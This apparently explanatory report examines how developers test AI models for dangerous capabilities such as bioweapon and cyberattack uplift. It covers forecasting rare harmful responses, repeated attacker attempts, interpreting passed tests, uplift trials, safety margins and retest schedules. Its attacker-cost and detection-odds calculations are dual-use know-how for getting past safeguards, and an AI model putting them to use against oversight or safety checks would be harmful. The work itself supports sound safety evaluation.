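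They did this for large sets of requests and concentrated on the requests with the highest probabilities. If $q(n)$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ requests, then

$$-\ln(-\ln q(n))$$

rises in roughly a straight line as $\ln n$ increases. Researchers can therefore fit a line to a small sample and extend it. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. The line then predicts about 0.6% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

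Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, but a forecast with that margin is much better than a report of zero.

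The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the sample and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the samples, whereas a popular model may handle billions a day. The method also needs probabilities above zero to extrapolate from. It suits short answers, where the model's own probabilities are easy to read. A cyberattack with 30 steps has no single probability to look up, so evaluators would have to have the model attempt it many times, which they were hoping to avoid.

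Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast how many of a set of problems a model would solve if it had many attempts at each. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution, fit the curve to the results so far, and use it to predict the results of further attempts. They also use their remaining attempts on the hardest problems, because learning whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. Evaluators could use the same approach on a set of proxy tasks if the model has solved a few of them, but if it has solved none, the shape of the curve near zero is mostly guesswork.

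### When failures repeat

The formula for $k$ attempts treats each one as a fresh draw with the same chance of success. An average score on a set of tasks doesn't reveal whether that is true. Each of these three invented models has an average success rate of 1% on 100 tasks:

| Success rates on the 100 tasks | Tasks solved after 100 attempts at each |
|---|---|
| 1% on every task | About 63 |
| 10% on ten tasks, 0% on the rest | 10 |
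| 100% on one task, 0% on the rest | 1 |

If evaluators gave each task one attempt, they would expect one success from any of the models, so they have to repeat the same tasks to find out which model they have.

Real models are somewhere in between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over a whole set usually fell much more slowly, because a few items had success rates so low that they stayed unsolved through a great many attempts. Evaluators who put a benchmark's average score into the formula will therefore tend to overstate how much retries help across the whole benchmark, and badly understate how much they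 help on the tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

A model's results can vary a lot even on a task it usually handles well. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that a leading model completed one task properly in 27 of 32 runs and did damage in the other 5. An auditor who watched one run would have had an 84% chance of missing the damage, and one who watched ten would have had an 18% chance.

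When a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, a hundred failures may provide little more evidence than one. An attacker who kept the same set-up would gain just as little from retrying. Wei and colleagues saw agents get stuck repeating one command, and extra steps did not fix this. An attacker who noticed the problem would change the instructions. Evaluators should also change the instructions between attempts, so that the failures don't all have the same cause.

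Kaur gives a rough correction for failures that go together. If the trials come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), evaluators should divide the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If a model fails all 25 attempts at each of 12 tasks and $\rho$ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit on the success rate rises from 1% to over 3%. When every trial fails, the results have no variation, so evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from them. They would have to estimate it from the results of a stronger model that sometimes succeeds.

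Developers seldom publish the data readers need to allow for many attempts. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were this bad. Readers can't work out from the report what share of all responses were worse than a standard refusal.

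Kaur also warns against counting each step of a connected effort as a trial. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt has to start over without using what the expert learned. One such attempt may still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed questions. If an expert's attempt would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. These percentages are made up. To measure the real ones, evaluators would have to make such attempts against a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

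An attacker who learns between tries does better than the formula predicts. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the rate stays at 1%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this kind of learning from their forecasts, but it gave the biggest gain in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Some improvements make retries less useful, though. When Wei and colleagues trained a model for longer on its own successes, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers became less varied and it solved fewer tasks when it had many attempts.

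### When it pays to keep trying

An attacker will keep trying only if the expected cost is worth it. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At a success rate of 1% and $10 an attempt, the average cost is $1,000, which is very little for a criminal who hopes to collect a ransom. If each attempt cost $10,000, it would be $1 million.

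The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who has 100 candidate answers but can use only one, and can't tell which ones work, is back to a 1% chance. An imperfect check helps a lot. If it accepts every working answer and 10% of the others, it leaves about 11 candidates, of which one works on average.

A failure may also alert somebody. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance $a$ of getting the attacker shut out for good. Every attempt then ends in success, in discovery, or in a quiet failure that leaves the attacker free to start again. However many attempts the attacker can afford, the chance of ever succeeding is

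$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being discovered, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being discovered. This falls to 2% if the chance of discovery is 50%. Evaluators who want to use this calculation in an inability argument need evidence for $a$, the chance of discovery, and it should come from the defences the attacker would actually face.

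Repeated attempts are often practical in software. Success is usually obvious, failures on a private copy of the program alert nobody, and Wei and colleagues point out that the rewards can justify spending heavily on computation. For live systems, they count only the first attempt, which is probably too strict when a target allows a few mistakes.

Laboratory work allows far fewer attempts. If one attempt takes two weeks, an attacker working alone can make 26 in a year. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in that year. Each attempt uses up materials, feedback is slow, and the attacker may never find out which step went wrong. Running several batches side by side would save time, but a beginner may ruin them all in the same way.

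Practice can raise the success rate, but people disagree about how quickly. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* says that someone new to laboratory work often needs months with experienced scientists to learn skills such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid. One reader, who had learned to use a pipette as a high school intern, replied that this was a weak safeguard. Both could be right, since the intern presumably had someone to learn from.

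Slow attempts also limit how many trials evaluators can run. Evaluators would need 292 failed trials to show that an attacker with only five attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, nearly twice as many as the largest public laboratory trial had participants. They will usually have to run fewer and find out why each one failed. A volunteer who dropped a sample might well succeed next time, whereas one who never understood the procedure would probably fail again.

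## Deciding what a passed test shows

A fictional developer gives its new model 200 written questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The model answers 70% correctly, and the pass mark is 50%. The developer can no longer use this test to rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the pass doesn't show that it would.

The evaluators first look for questions that the model may have seen in training. They find 50 that had been on a public website for a year. The model got 48 of those right, and 92 (61%) of the other 150. On those 150 alone it still passes, but by 11 points instead of 20.

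As an extreme case of memorisation, imagine a program that consists only of a table of the right answers to the 200 questions. It would score 100% but couldn't answer a 201st question. Nobody thinks language models work this way, but evaluators can't distinguish the table from a skilled model by the score alone. If they infer a skill from the score, they are assuming that the model would also do well on other questions. They can check this by testing it on new questions written after its training ended.

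Learning that a model passed a test by memorisation is less reassuring if an attacker only needs facts, because a model that has memorised a published procedure can still recite it to someone who couldn't find it. It is more reassuring if the attacker needs help with troubleshooting, because each attacker's problem is a little different.

### Easy tests and remaining steps

A model can also pass because the task was easy. Duvenaud gives the example of a test in which a model tries to make people believe something false. This is easy if they trust the model or don't care about the subject, and hard if they are experts. It isn't clear whether a real attack would be more like the easy case or the hard one.

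Ho and Berg have a similar doubt about the troubleshooting questions in LAB-Bench. Each question gives the model a public laboratory procedure with errors added, and the model has to find them. An attacker could look up the correct procedure, so a model that passes may be offering help the attacker doesn't need.

Even useful help may not be enough to complete an attack. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026), points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each have less than a 1% chance of all succeeding. She concludes that the odds would stay extremely low even if a model helped with some steps. But if a model made three of the seven certain, the chance of success would rise from 0.8% to

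$$0.5^4 \approx 6\%$$

This attacker would still probably fail. But if 20 attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from about 15% to 72%. Olvera's argument is therefore better evidence that any one amateur would fail than that a model adds little danger. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and some real steps may be much harder.

### How much a pass should raise the estimate

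The value of a pass depends on how often harmless models pass. Say the fictional developer thought there was a 10% chance that its model was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| How often a harmless model would pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 5% | 68% |

A multiple-choice test of textbook facts probably belongs in the first row, because many models that couldn't help an attacker would pass it. A realistic exercise that included the hardest steps would be closer to the last row. The developer thinks half of all harmless models would pass its test, so it puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 17%.

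Ho and Berg call good scores on biology benchmarks "highly ambiguous". They make a partial exception for the Virology Capabilities Test because they think that when models outscore experts on it, it is more credible that models could help amateurs. But they remain wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

If the test is close enough to the harm, a pass needs little interpretation. OpenAI's models showed that they could break into a real company when they broke into Hugging Face, so nobody has to argue about whether a practice network was realistic. The break-in doesn't prove that they could shut down a power grid.

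Barnett and Thiergart say that safeguards must cover at least the abilities a model has shown, and should go further because a pass shows only the minimum the model can do. Some flaws in a test, such as a missing tool, make it harder to pass, so an imperfect test alone is not a reason to dismiss a pass.

A developer that responds to every pass by asking for a harder test may never act, because it can always find some difference between a test and a real attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass quick tests but the evidence is too weak for a strong public case that the risk is high.

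### Righetti's gold-standard trial

To avoid an endless series of harder tests, Righetti proposes starting with a result that would convince people and working backwards. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, he describes a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet.

Each participant gets $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They have to find and adapt a procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' checks on customers and learn the practical skills themselves. Anyone who succeeds wins a large sum of money. Righetti thinks experts and decision-makers could agree that a model that passes such a test poses massive risks, and that its developer should bear the cost of controlling them.

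He allows for changes that would make the trial safer. Participants could work on a defective virus that would cause mild, treatable symptoms at worst, while an expert supervised them. A trusted team working with law enforcement could do the most dangerous steps separately.

Righetti wants people to agree on the test before anyone runs it, partly because governments need a justification that reasonable people can accept before imposing costly restrictions. But his proposal leaves open who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or it would take 50%.

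Pass marks have also caused problems in simpler trials. Ho and Berg discuss one in which Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have had to score 125%. That would be impossible if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic didn't say in its report whether it did.

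### Objections from readers

The reader who had learned to use a pipette in high school also pointed out that many people have worked in a laboratory for a month. An attacker could be one of them, or pay one to teach the basic skills. A trial of complete beginners would miss this attacker. The reader suggested several levels of test for different levels of danger.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, has since made a similar argument in more detail. It estimates that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. If this is right, a pass on a hard troubleshooting test is more worrying than it looks, because the model may supply the skill that takes years to learn while the attacker learns the rest in weeks.

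The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives mixed evidence. Novices without models did better than expected at growing cells, a task experts had thought would depend on skills learned from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the main sequence of tasks.

Another reader asked what would follow if both groups in the gold-standard trial did well. Righetti replied that this would be bad, but that AI wouldn't be making the difference, so adding safeguards to models probably wouldn't reduce the risk.

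If the model made no difference, governments would do better to restrict materials and equipment. But a trial in which nearly everyone succeeds leaves little room for a model to improve the success rate. Before concluding that the model made no difference, evaluators would need to check whether people who used it finished sooner, or repeat the trial with a harder task.

### Karnofsky's limit evals

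Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, makes a related proposal. A tripwire is an ability that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place. Karnofsky wants to pair each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anybody could in principle run within about a year. His sketches include:

- For basic biological or chemical weapons, determined people without deep expertise attempt safe tasks as hard as producing one, with or without the model.
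- For cyberattacks by a state with moderate resources, experts like those it would employ use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part.
- For persuasion, professionals use the model to try to change votes or opinions much more cheaply than existing methods do.

For advanced weapons, he cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The organisers wanted to learn how easily other countries could do the same, and the experiment didn't require anyone to build a bomb.

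Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval and still not be dangerous in the real world. But nobody would then have a practical way to find out whether it is dangerous, so he thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption, even if the safeguards are burdensome. This is a better stopping rule than waiting for a test that convinces everybody, because somebody can always object to a test.

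Limit evals could also make easy-to-run tests more useful, because a team designing such a test would know exactly which harder task it was a proxy for.

### What researchers had run by late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a trial that met Righetti's full specification by November 2026. The trial by Hong and colleagues came closest.

| | Righetti's proposal | The 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
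| Task | Make a virus from start to finish | Separate tasks that model the process, some of them simplified |
| Laboratory | Like one in a garage | Fully equipped |
| Materials | Participants find and buy them | Participants choose from an inventory |
| Time | Perhaps three months | Eight weeks |
| Reward | A large prize for success | Hourly pay and a bonus for finishing |

A clear success for the group with models would still have left doubts about buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. The trial was informative anyway, because fewer people completed the core sequence than experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete it, but fewer than 7% of each group did.

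In a post for METR (2026), Righetti wrote that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline. If another trial finds, for example, that models raise success by 15 percentage points, people will have a better idea of what that means.

He put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gave for LAB-Bench, and said the main obstacle to running more trials was the need for skilled staff. Four people had worked on this one for over a year. The full proposal would cost more, since giving 153 people $50,000 each comes to $7.65 million.

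Companies released four leading models while the trial was running, so Righetti doesn't expect a trial for every release. He suggests running one about every six months to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do.

By the time a trial ends, its result may no longer apply to the newest models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague re-examined the DNA assembly task for SecureBio and RAND. Of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials, 56 had appeared to choose the right ones but only 12 had completed the task, so poor manual skill had seemed to be the main obstacle.

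But notebooks showed that, in their last attempts, 27 people had used the wrong pieces of DNA and another 4 had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures, so a new trial could find more uplift.

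Tests designed to show that a model can help experts are less developed. The METR post says that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new research. It calls for pilot studies to begin now.

### Three responses to a pass

The fictional developer has to decide what to do about the 17% chance that its model is dangerous. It could order a harder test and release the model in the meantime. It could add safeguards as a precaution and also run the harder test. Or it could treat the threshold as reached and delay the release until it has strong safeguards and better protection against theft of the weights.

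Suppose the harder test takes six months and costs $2 million. A dangerous model without safeguards would add a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe during those six months, which is an expected loss of $500 million. Precautionary safeguards would cost $20 million, including lost business from refusing harmless questions, and prevent 90% of the expected loss. Treating the threshold as reached would cost $100 million and prevent 99%.

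| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test only | $2 million | $502 million | $89 million |
| Precautionary safeguards and harder test | $22 million | $72 million | $31 million |
| Treat threshold as reached | $100 million | $105 million | $101 million |

Running only the harder test is the cheapest response if the model is harmless and by far the most expensive if it is dangerous. If the developer responds the same way to two more passes, a dangerous model will have cost about $1.5 billion. Other people would bear most of that cost, so a developer that counted only its own costs would choose badly.

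With these figures, precautionary safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above about 4%. The developer's initial estimate was 10%, so it should have had them ready before the test. The METR post also recommends building safeguards early, because they take months to develop and companies can use the extra time to reduce mistaken refusals. In 2025, Ho and Berg thought precautions were largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

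Treating the threshold as reached makes more sense when the stakes are higher or the test is closer to the harm. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely, treating the threshold as reached and using precautionary safeguards would each have an expected cost of about $109 million. If, in addition, the chance that the model was dangerous were 68%, treating the threshold as reached would cost about $134 million and precautionary safeguards about $362 million. Wrongly treating the threshold as reached would still hurt innocent people, such as a researcher who had to wait months for a model that could have helped develop a vaccine.

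The calculation also depends on whether the developer can tighten safeguards after release. According to the METR post, a few months of higher risk is acceptable if the developer can do this and misuse is unlikely. Developers can't do this once a model's weights are public, so if a model passes the proxy test, a developer that plans to publish the weights would have to finish the harder test first.

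## Setting a safety margin and a date for retesting

A failed test is evidence about one model, tested with the methods evaluators knew at the time. An inability argument also assumes that nothing important will change while people rely on its conclusion, and that assumption becomes harder to believe every month. Four kinds of change can make it false.

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold |
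|---|---|
| Scaffolds | The same model does more with better software around it, as GPT-4 Turbo did with Naptime |
| Fine-tuning methods | Somebody finds a way to teach or bring out a skill that the evaluators couldn't |
| The price of computing | The attacker's money buys more tokens and more attempts |
| The model itself | The developer releases a successor that nobody has tested |

The third is easy to overlook because nobody has to invent anything. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with the same money can double the model's token budget. In AISI's illustration, that doubling added about 5 percentage points.

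In the first three rows the weights stay the same, so the developer can rerun the old test to see how much has changed, but a successor model needs its own test.

### Raising the alarm early

Developers can't test continuously, so they set the warning threshold some way below the dangerous level of capability. They can either lower the score that triggers a warning on the same tasks or use easier tasks.

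Suppose evaluators think a model would be dangerous if it solved 60% of a set of hard tasks, and they set a warning threshold of 30%. They are still testing the skill they care about, but the hard tasks may give no early warning, because a model that is far from solving any of them and one that is just short of solving many both score zero. Easier tasks would separate the two models, but the evaluators would then have to show that models, like people, learn to solve the easier tasks before the hard ones.

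Developers can also measure the margin by what goes into a model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an early rule that required a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, so using three times the computing power with methods three times as efficient is a ninefold increase. If a developer with a sixfold buffer tests after every fourfold increase, a model that only just avoided the alarm at one test will still be below the threshold at the next, and would need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach it.

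Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its log of policy updates that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

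### The gap between warning and danger

A margin works only if a model reaches the warning threshold long enough before it becomes dangerous for somebody to run a test and act on the result. Barnett and Thiergart call the ability that should appear first a precursor. They point out that developers' plans assume a sufficient gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, but argue that nobody can currently predict the size of this gap or even show that it exists.

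The precursor and the dangerous ability may depend on the same underlying improvement. For example, a model might fail at both finding software flaws (the precursor) and exploiting them (the dangerous ability) only because it loses track of long jobs. A better memory could then give it both abilities at once. Abilities may also arrive in jumps. A developer that tests one model before a jump and the next model after it will never see the stage when a model has only the precursor.

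Evaluators could earn some trust in a margin by forecasting each new model's results and publishing how accurate their forecasts were. Barnett and Thiergart found no such track record in 2024 and warn that few generations of models may be left in which to build one. Forecasters would need to know about changes in data, architecture and training methods, so they would depend on honest reports from developers.

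OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings suggest that the gap between one capability level and the next can be short. The company first treated a model as "High" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), and it named its first "Critical" model, GPT-6 Astra, about seven months later.

OpenAI had much less warning about Astra itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the finding that Astra might be at the critical level to 7 August. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September after gathering more evidence, concludes that the model did meet the threshold. Those 25 days may mostly reflect how long the extra tests took, in which case Astra was already at the critical level when the first warning came. The warning was still useful, because OpenAI used it to extend its monitoring of the model.

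### How long a margin lasts

If an ability grows at a steady rate, evaluators can convert a margin into time. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the alarm is at 10 hours, a quarter of that length. If the length of task that a developer's latest models can do doubles every $D$ months, the margin lasts

$$D \times \log_2\frac{40}{10} = 2D$$

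If the doubling time is four months, a margin of two doublings lasts eight months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which shortens the margin to 178 days, or a little under six months.

The margin has to cover the time from the last test that raised no alarm until stronger safeguards are working. Suppose the developer tests every three months, takes a month to run the tests and then needs three months to strengthen its safeguards. In the worst case, its models reach the alarm level the day after a test, and the safeguards are ready seven months later. That fits within eight months, but at METR's rate the safeguards would be five weeks late.

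The developer could fix this by lowering the alarm to

$$\frac{40}{2^{213/89}} \approx 7.6 \text{ hours}$$

where 213 is the number of days in seven months. Or it could keep the alarm at 10 hours and test every eight weeks. Since nobody knows which doubling time will hold next year, it should plan for the faster one.

Task length is only a rough measure of danger, partly because the measured length depends on the test settings. AISI's estimate for the best models was about seven times as long with a large token budget as with a small one. This difference is bigger than the safety margin in the example.

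The length also comes with a success rate. METR's figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model that completes half of all 10-hour tasks will complete a 40-hour task with probability

$$0.5^{40/10} \approx 6\%$$

So a model that has only just set off the alarm already succeeds at the dangerous task in about one of every 16 attempts. An attacker who gets ten independent attempts has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who expect repeated attempts should define the dangerous level by a success rate much lower than 50%, which makes the safety margin smaller than they thought.

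METR's trend also comes mostly from software tasks, so it may be a reasonable guide to how fast cyber skills grow but a poor guide to how fast models get better at helping with laboratory work. A single model with fixed weights improves only as people find better ways to use it, and the trend, which tracks a series of new models, provides little evidence of how fast that happens.

### When tests are late and scores are too low

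*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how imperfect tests delay an alarm. In the model, danger ranges from 0 to 10, and evaluators estimate it as the highest level at which any test has detected danger. This estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

If the tests detect danger at a constant rate $k$ along the scale, the estimate settles at about $1/k$ below the true level. Once the true level $y$ has passed a threshold $y^*$, the chance that evaluators have noticed is

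$$1-e^{-k(y-y^*)}$$

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, and set the threshold at 5. The better set detected the crossing after another 0.5 units of progress on average, and the worse set after 1.5. The worse set also had an almost 10% chance of never detecting it.

They then assumed that evaluators had few tests for levels above 6. The worse set now missed the crossing 40% of the time. When they also moved the threshold above 6, both sets missed it more than 80% of the time. A low threshold therefore helps partly because more tests lie above it, and these can catch a model that the first tests missed. A developer that builds tests only up to its alarm level loses this advantage.

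Evaluators who tested only for the most severe dangers would see no trend towards the threshold, and might be unprepared when a model crossed it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers.

These numbers are illustrations, and Bova and colleagues don't expect their assumptions to hold in practice. For instance, they assume that dangers lie on one scale, which real dangers don't. But the 40-hour example shows how the two problems they describe, low estimates and late detection, add up.

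Suppose weak elicitation makes every model look half as capable as it is. When the tests show 10 hours, the true figure is 20, so one of the margin's two doublings is already used up. Suppose also that the developer tests every four months, and that its models measured just under 10 hours last time. With a four-month doubling time, the next test will show almost 20 hours when the true figure is almost 40. Weak elicitation or infrequent testing alone would have left about four months to respond, but together they leave none. With a doubling time of 89 days, the next test would come about a month after the models became dangerous.

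Delay in building good tests makes both problems worse. Bova and colleagues point out that starting late leaves evaluators with less information about the trend, so they are more likely to aim their new tests at the wrong level. If their past estimates were too low, forecasts based on them will be too low. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results they would expect if their current estimate were right, and which if it were too low.

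If competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests, the effect can stay hidden for a while, because existing tests remain accurate until models become too capable for them to measure. In the simulations, the estimates then suddenly fell far behind the models' actual capabilities, so a record of accurate estimates is weak evidence that the next one will be right.

### Intervals and triggers

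Early frameworks set fixed intervals for retesting. Anthropic at first required testing every three months, and once finished a round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it changed the rule to require testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training, arguing that the shorter interval had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

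That was a choice between rushed tests, which understate what a model can do, and infrequent tests, which detect new capabilities late. At METR's rate, task length would grow fourfold in six months, which would use up the whole margin in the example. Three months of growth would use up half of it.

In its May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced those figures with regular testing and an "alert threshold" that flags a model if it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This threshold ties the size of the margin to the testing schedule, as the calculation above does, but the framework no longer gives an interval that outsiders can check.

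Anthropic now reports on risk both on a schedule and when certain events occur. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish an extra analysis after finding that one poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

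Each report must include evidence about the abilities of every model it covers, so an old model is reviewed again when methods have improved. But the policy doesn't set an interval for rerunning the tests, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. A report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest regular assessment may be seven months old by then.

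OpenAI relies more on launches to prompt retesting. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* was published on 15 April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, with reports published alongside each new model. A launch is a sensible trigger for testing a successor, but it won't prompt a retest when a new scaffold makes last year's model more useful. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

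A developer can cover both cases by giving each conclusion an expiry date and listing events that would make it expire sooner. For example, a result might stand for three months unless the price of tokens halves or a new model does better on general benchmarks. Each month, evaluators could also run a few practice tasks with the best public scaffold. If the score jumped, they would repeat the full test without waiting for the expiry date.

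### Models that can't be recalled

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can act when it arrives. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, evaluators can retest it with the latest methods, and the developer can restrict or withdraw it if the result is worse. The conclusion therefore has to hold only until the developer can respond to the next test. This also requires keeping the weights secure, because the developer can't restrict or withdraw a stolen copy.

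Once a developer has published the weights, the conclusion has to hold against every method that anyone invents while the model is still worth using. Suppose better scaffolds and fine-tuning double the length of task that the same weights can handle each year. This rate is invented. To allow for six months of such progress, a hosted model needs a margin of

$$2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$$

whereas a published model that people use for five years needs a margin of

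$$2^5 = 32$$

Even worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models covers only the methods known at the time.

Five years may be too long, because an attacker has little reason to use an old model once a more capable one is freely available. But a developer who relies on this is arguing that its model adds little to a danger somebody else has already created, rather than that the model is incapable of the harm. The first developer to publish dangerous weights can't make this argument.

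A developer that is unsure of its margin can host the model for a year before publishing the weights. It can then measure how much the model's scores rose that year because of better methods, and use that rate instead of guessing one.

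## Judging a developer's published claim of inability

Most people who want to check an inability argument can't rerun the tests. They have to work from the developer's system card, and they can start with four questions:

1. What did the developer measure? Note the tasks, the version of the model, its tools and token budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark.
2. What is the narrowest claim that the results support? Compare it with the claim the developer makes.
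3. Which premise carries the most weight? Look for the one that would overturn the conclusion if it were false, and check the evidence for it.
4. What did the developer leave out? Common gaps are untested routes, missing pass marks, results with a larger budget and the opinions of outsiders.

It also helps to ask what result would have led the developer to conclude that the model had the capability. If a higher score would have, the claim of inability depends on the model's failure on the proxy test. If no score would have, the claim depends on someone's judgement, and the reader needs to know whose judgement it was and what evidence that person had seen.

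### Finding the evidence in a system card

Capability thresholds take up only part of a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which is more than 200 pages long, the main conclusions are on pages 12 to 14 and the tests behind them start on page 166. The equivalent part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts on page 71. Readers who begin with the conclusions can more easily tell which later results matter.

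Some tests reported in a system card don't count towards its conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments". A low score on one of these additional assessments may have had no influence on the decision.

Readers also need to know which version of the model took the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and used the highest score. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), results come from the final version with its safeguards on, unless otherwise specified. Readers of that card have to check which version took each dangerous-capability test, because a low score might only reflect refusals.

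Refusal rates can differ greatly between versions of the same model. SecureBio gave hazardous requests to two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's external filters switched off. The first version refused about 2% of them. OpenAI supplied the second after hearing about this result, and it refused them all. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores, so those scores measure what the model can do when it answers, not how much help the public could get from it.

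A launch announcement can show whether a developer has a better scaffold than the one it used in its safety tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, from November 2026, reports that the model scored 12.8% on a software benchmark with a simple scaffold and 39.0% with Google's own. When a developer's own scaffold triples a score in a launch announcement, readers should check that the developer also used that scaffold to test whether the model is dangerous.

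Cards also change after publication. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. These agents may have more time and more tools than the model had in the original tests, even though the weights are the same.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for all its earlier models. It hadn't concluded that Opus 4 had the ability, but it couldn't clearly rule it out.

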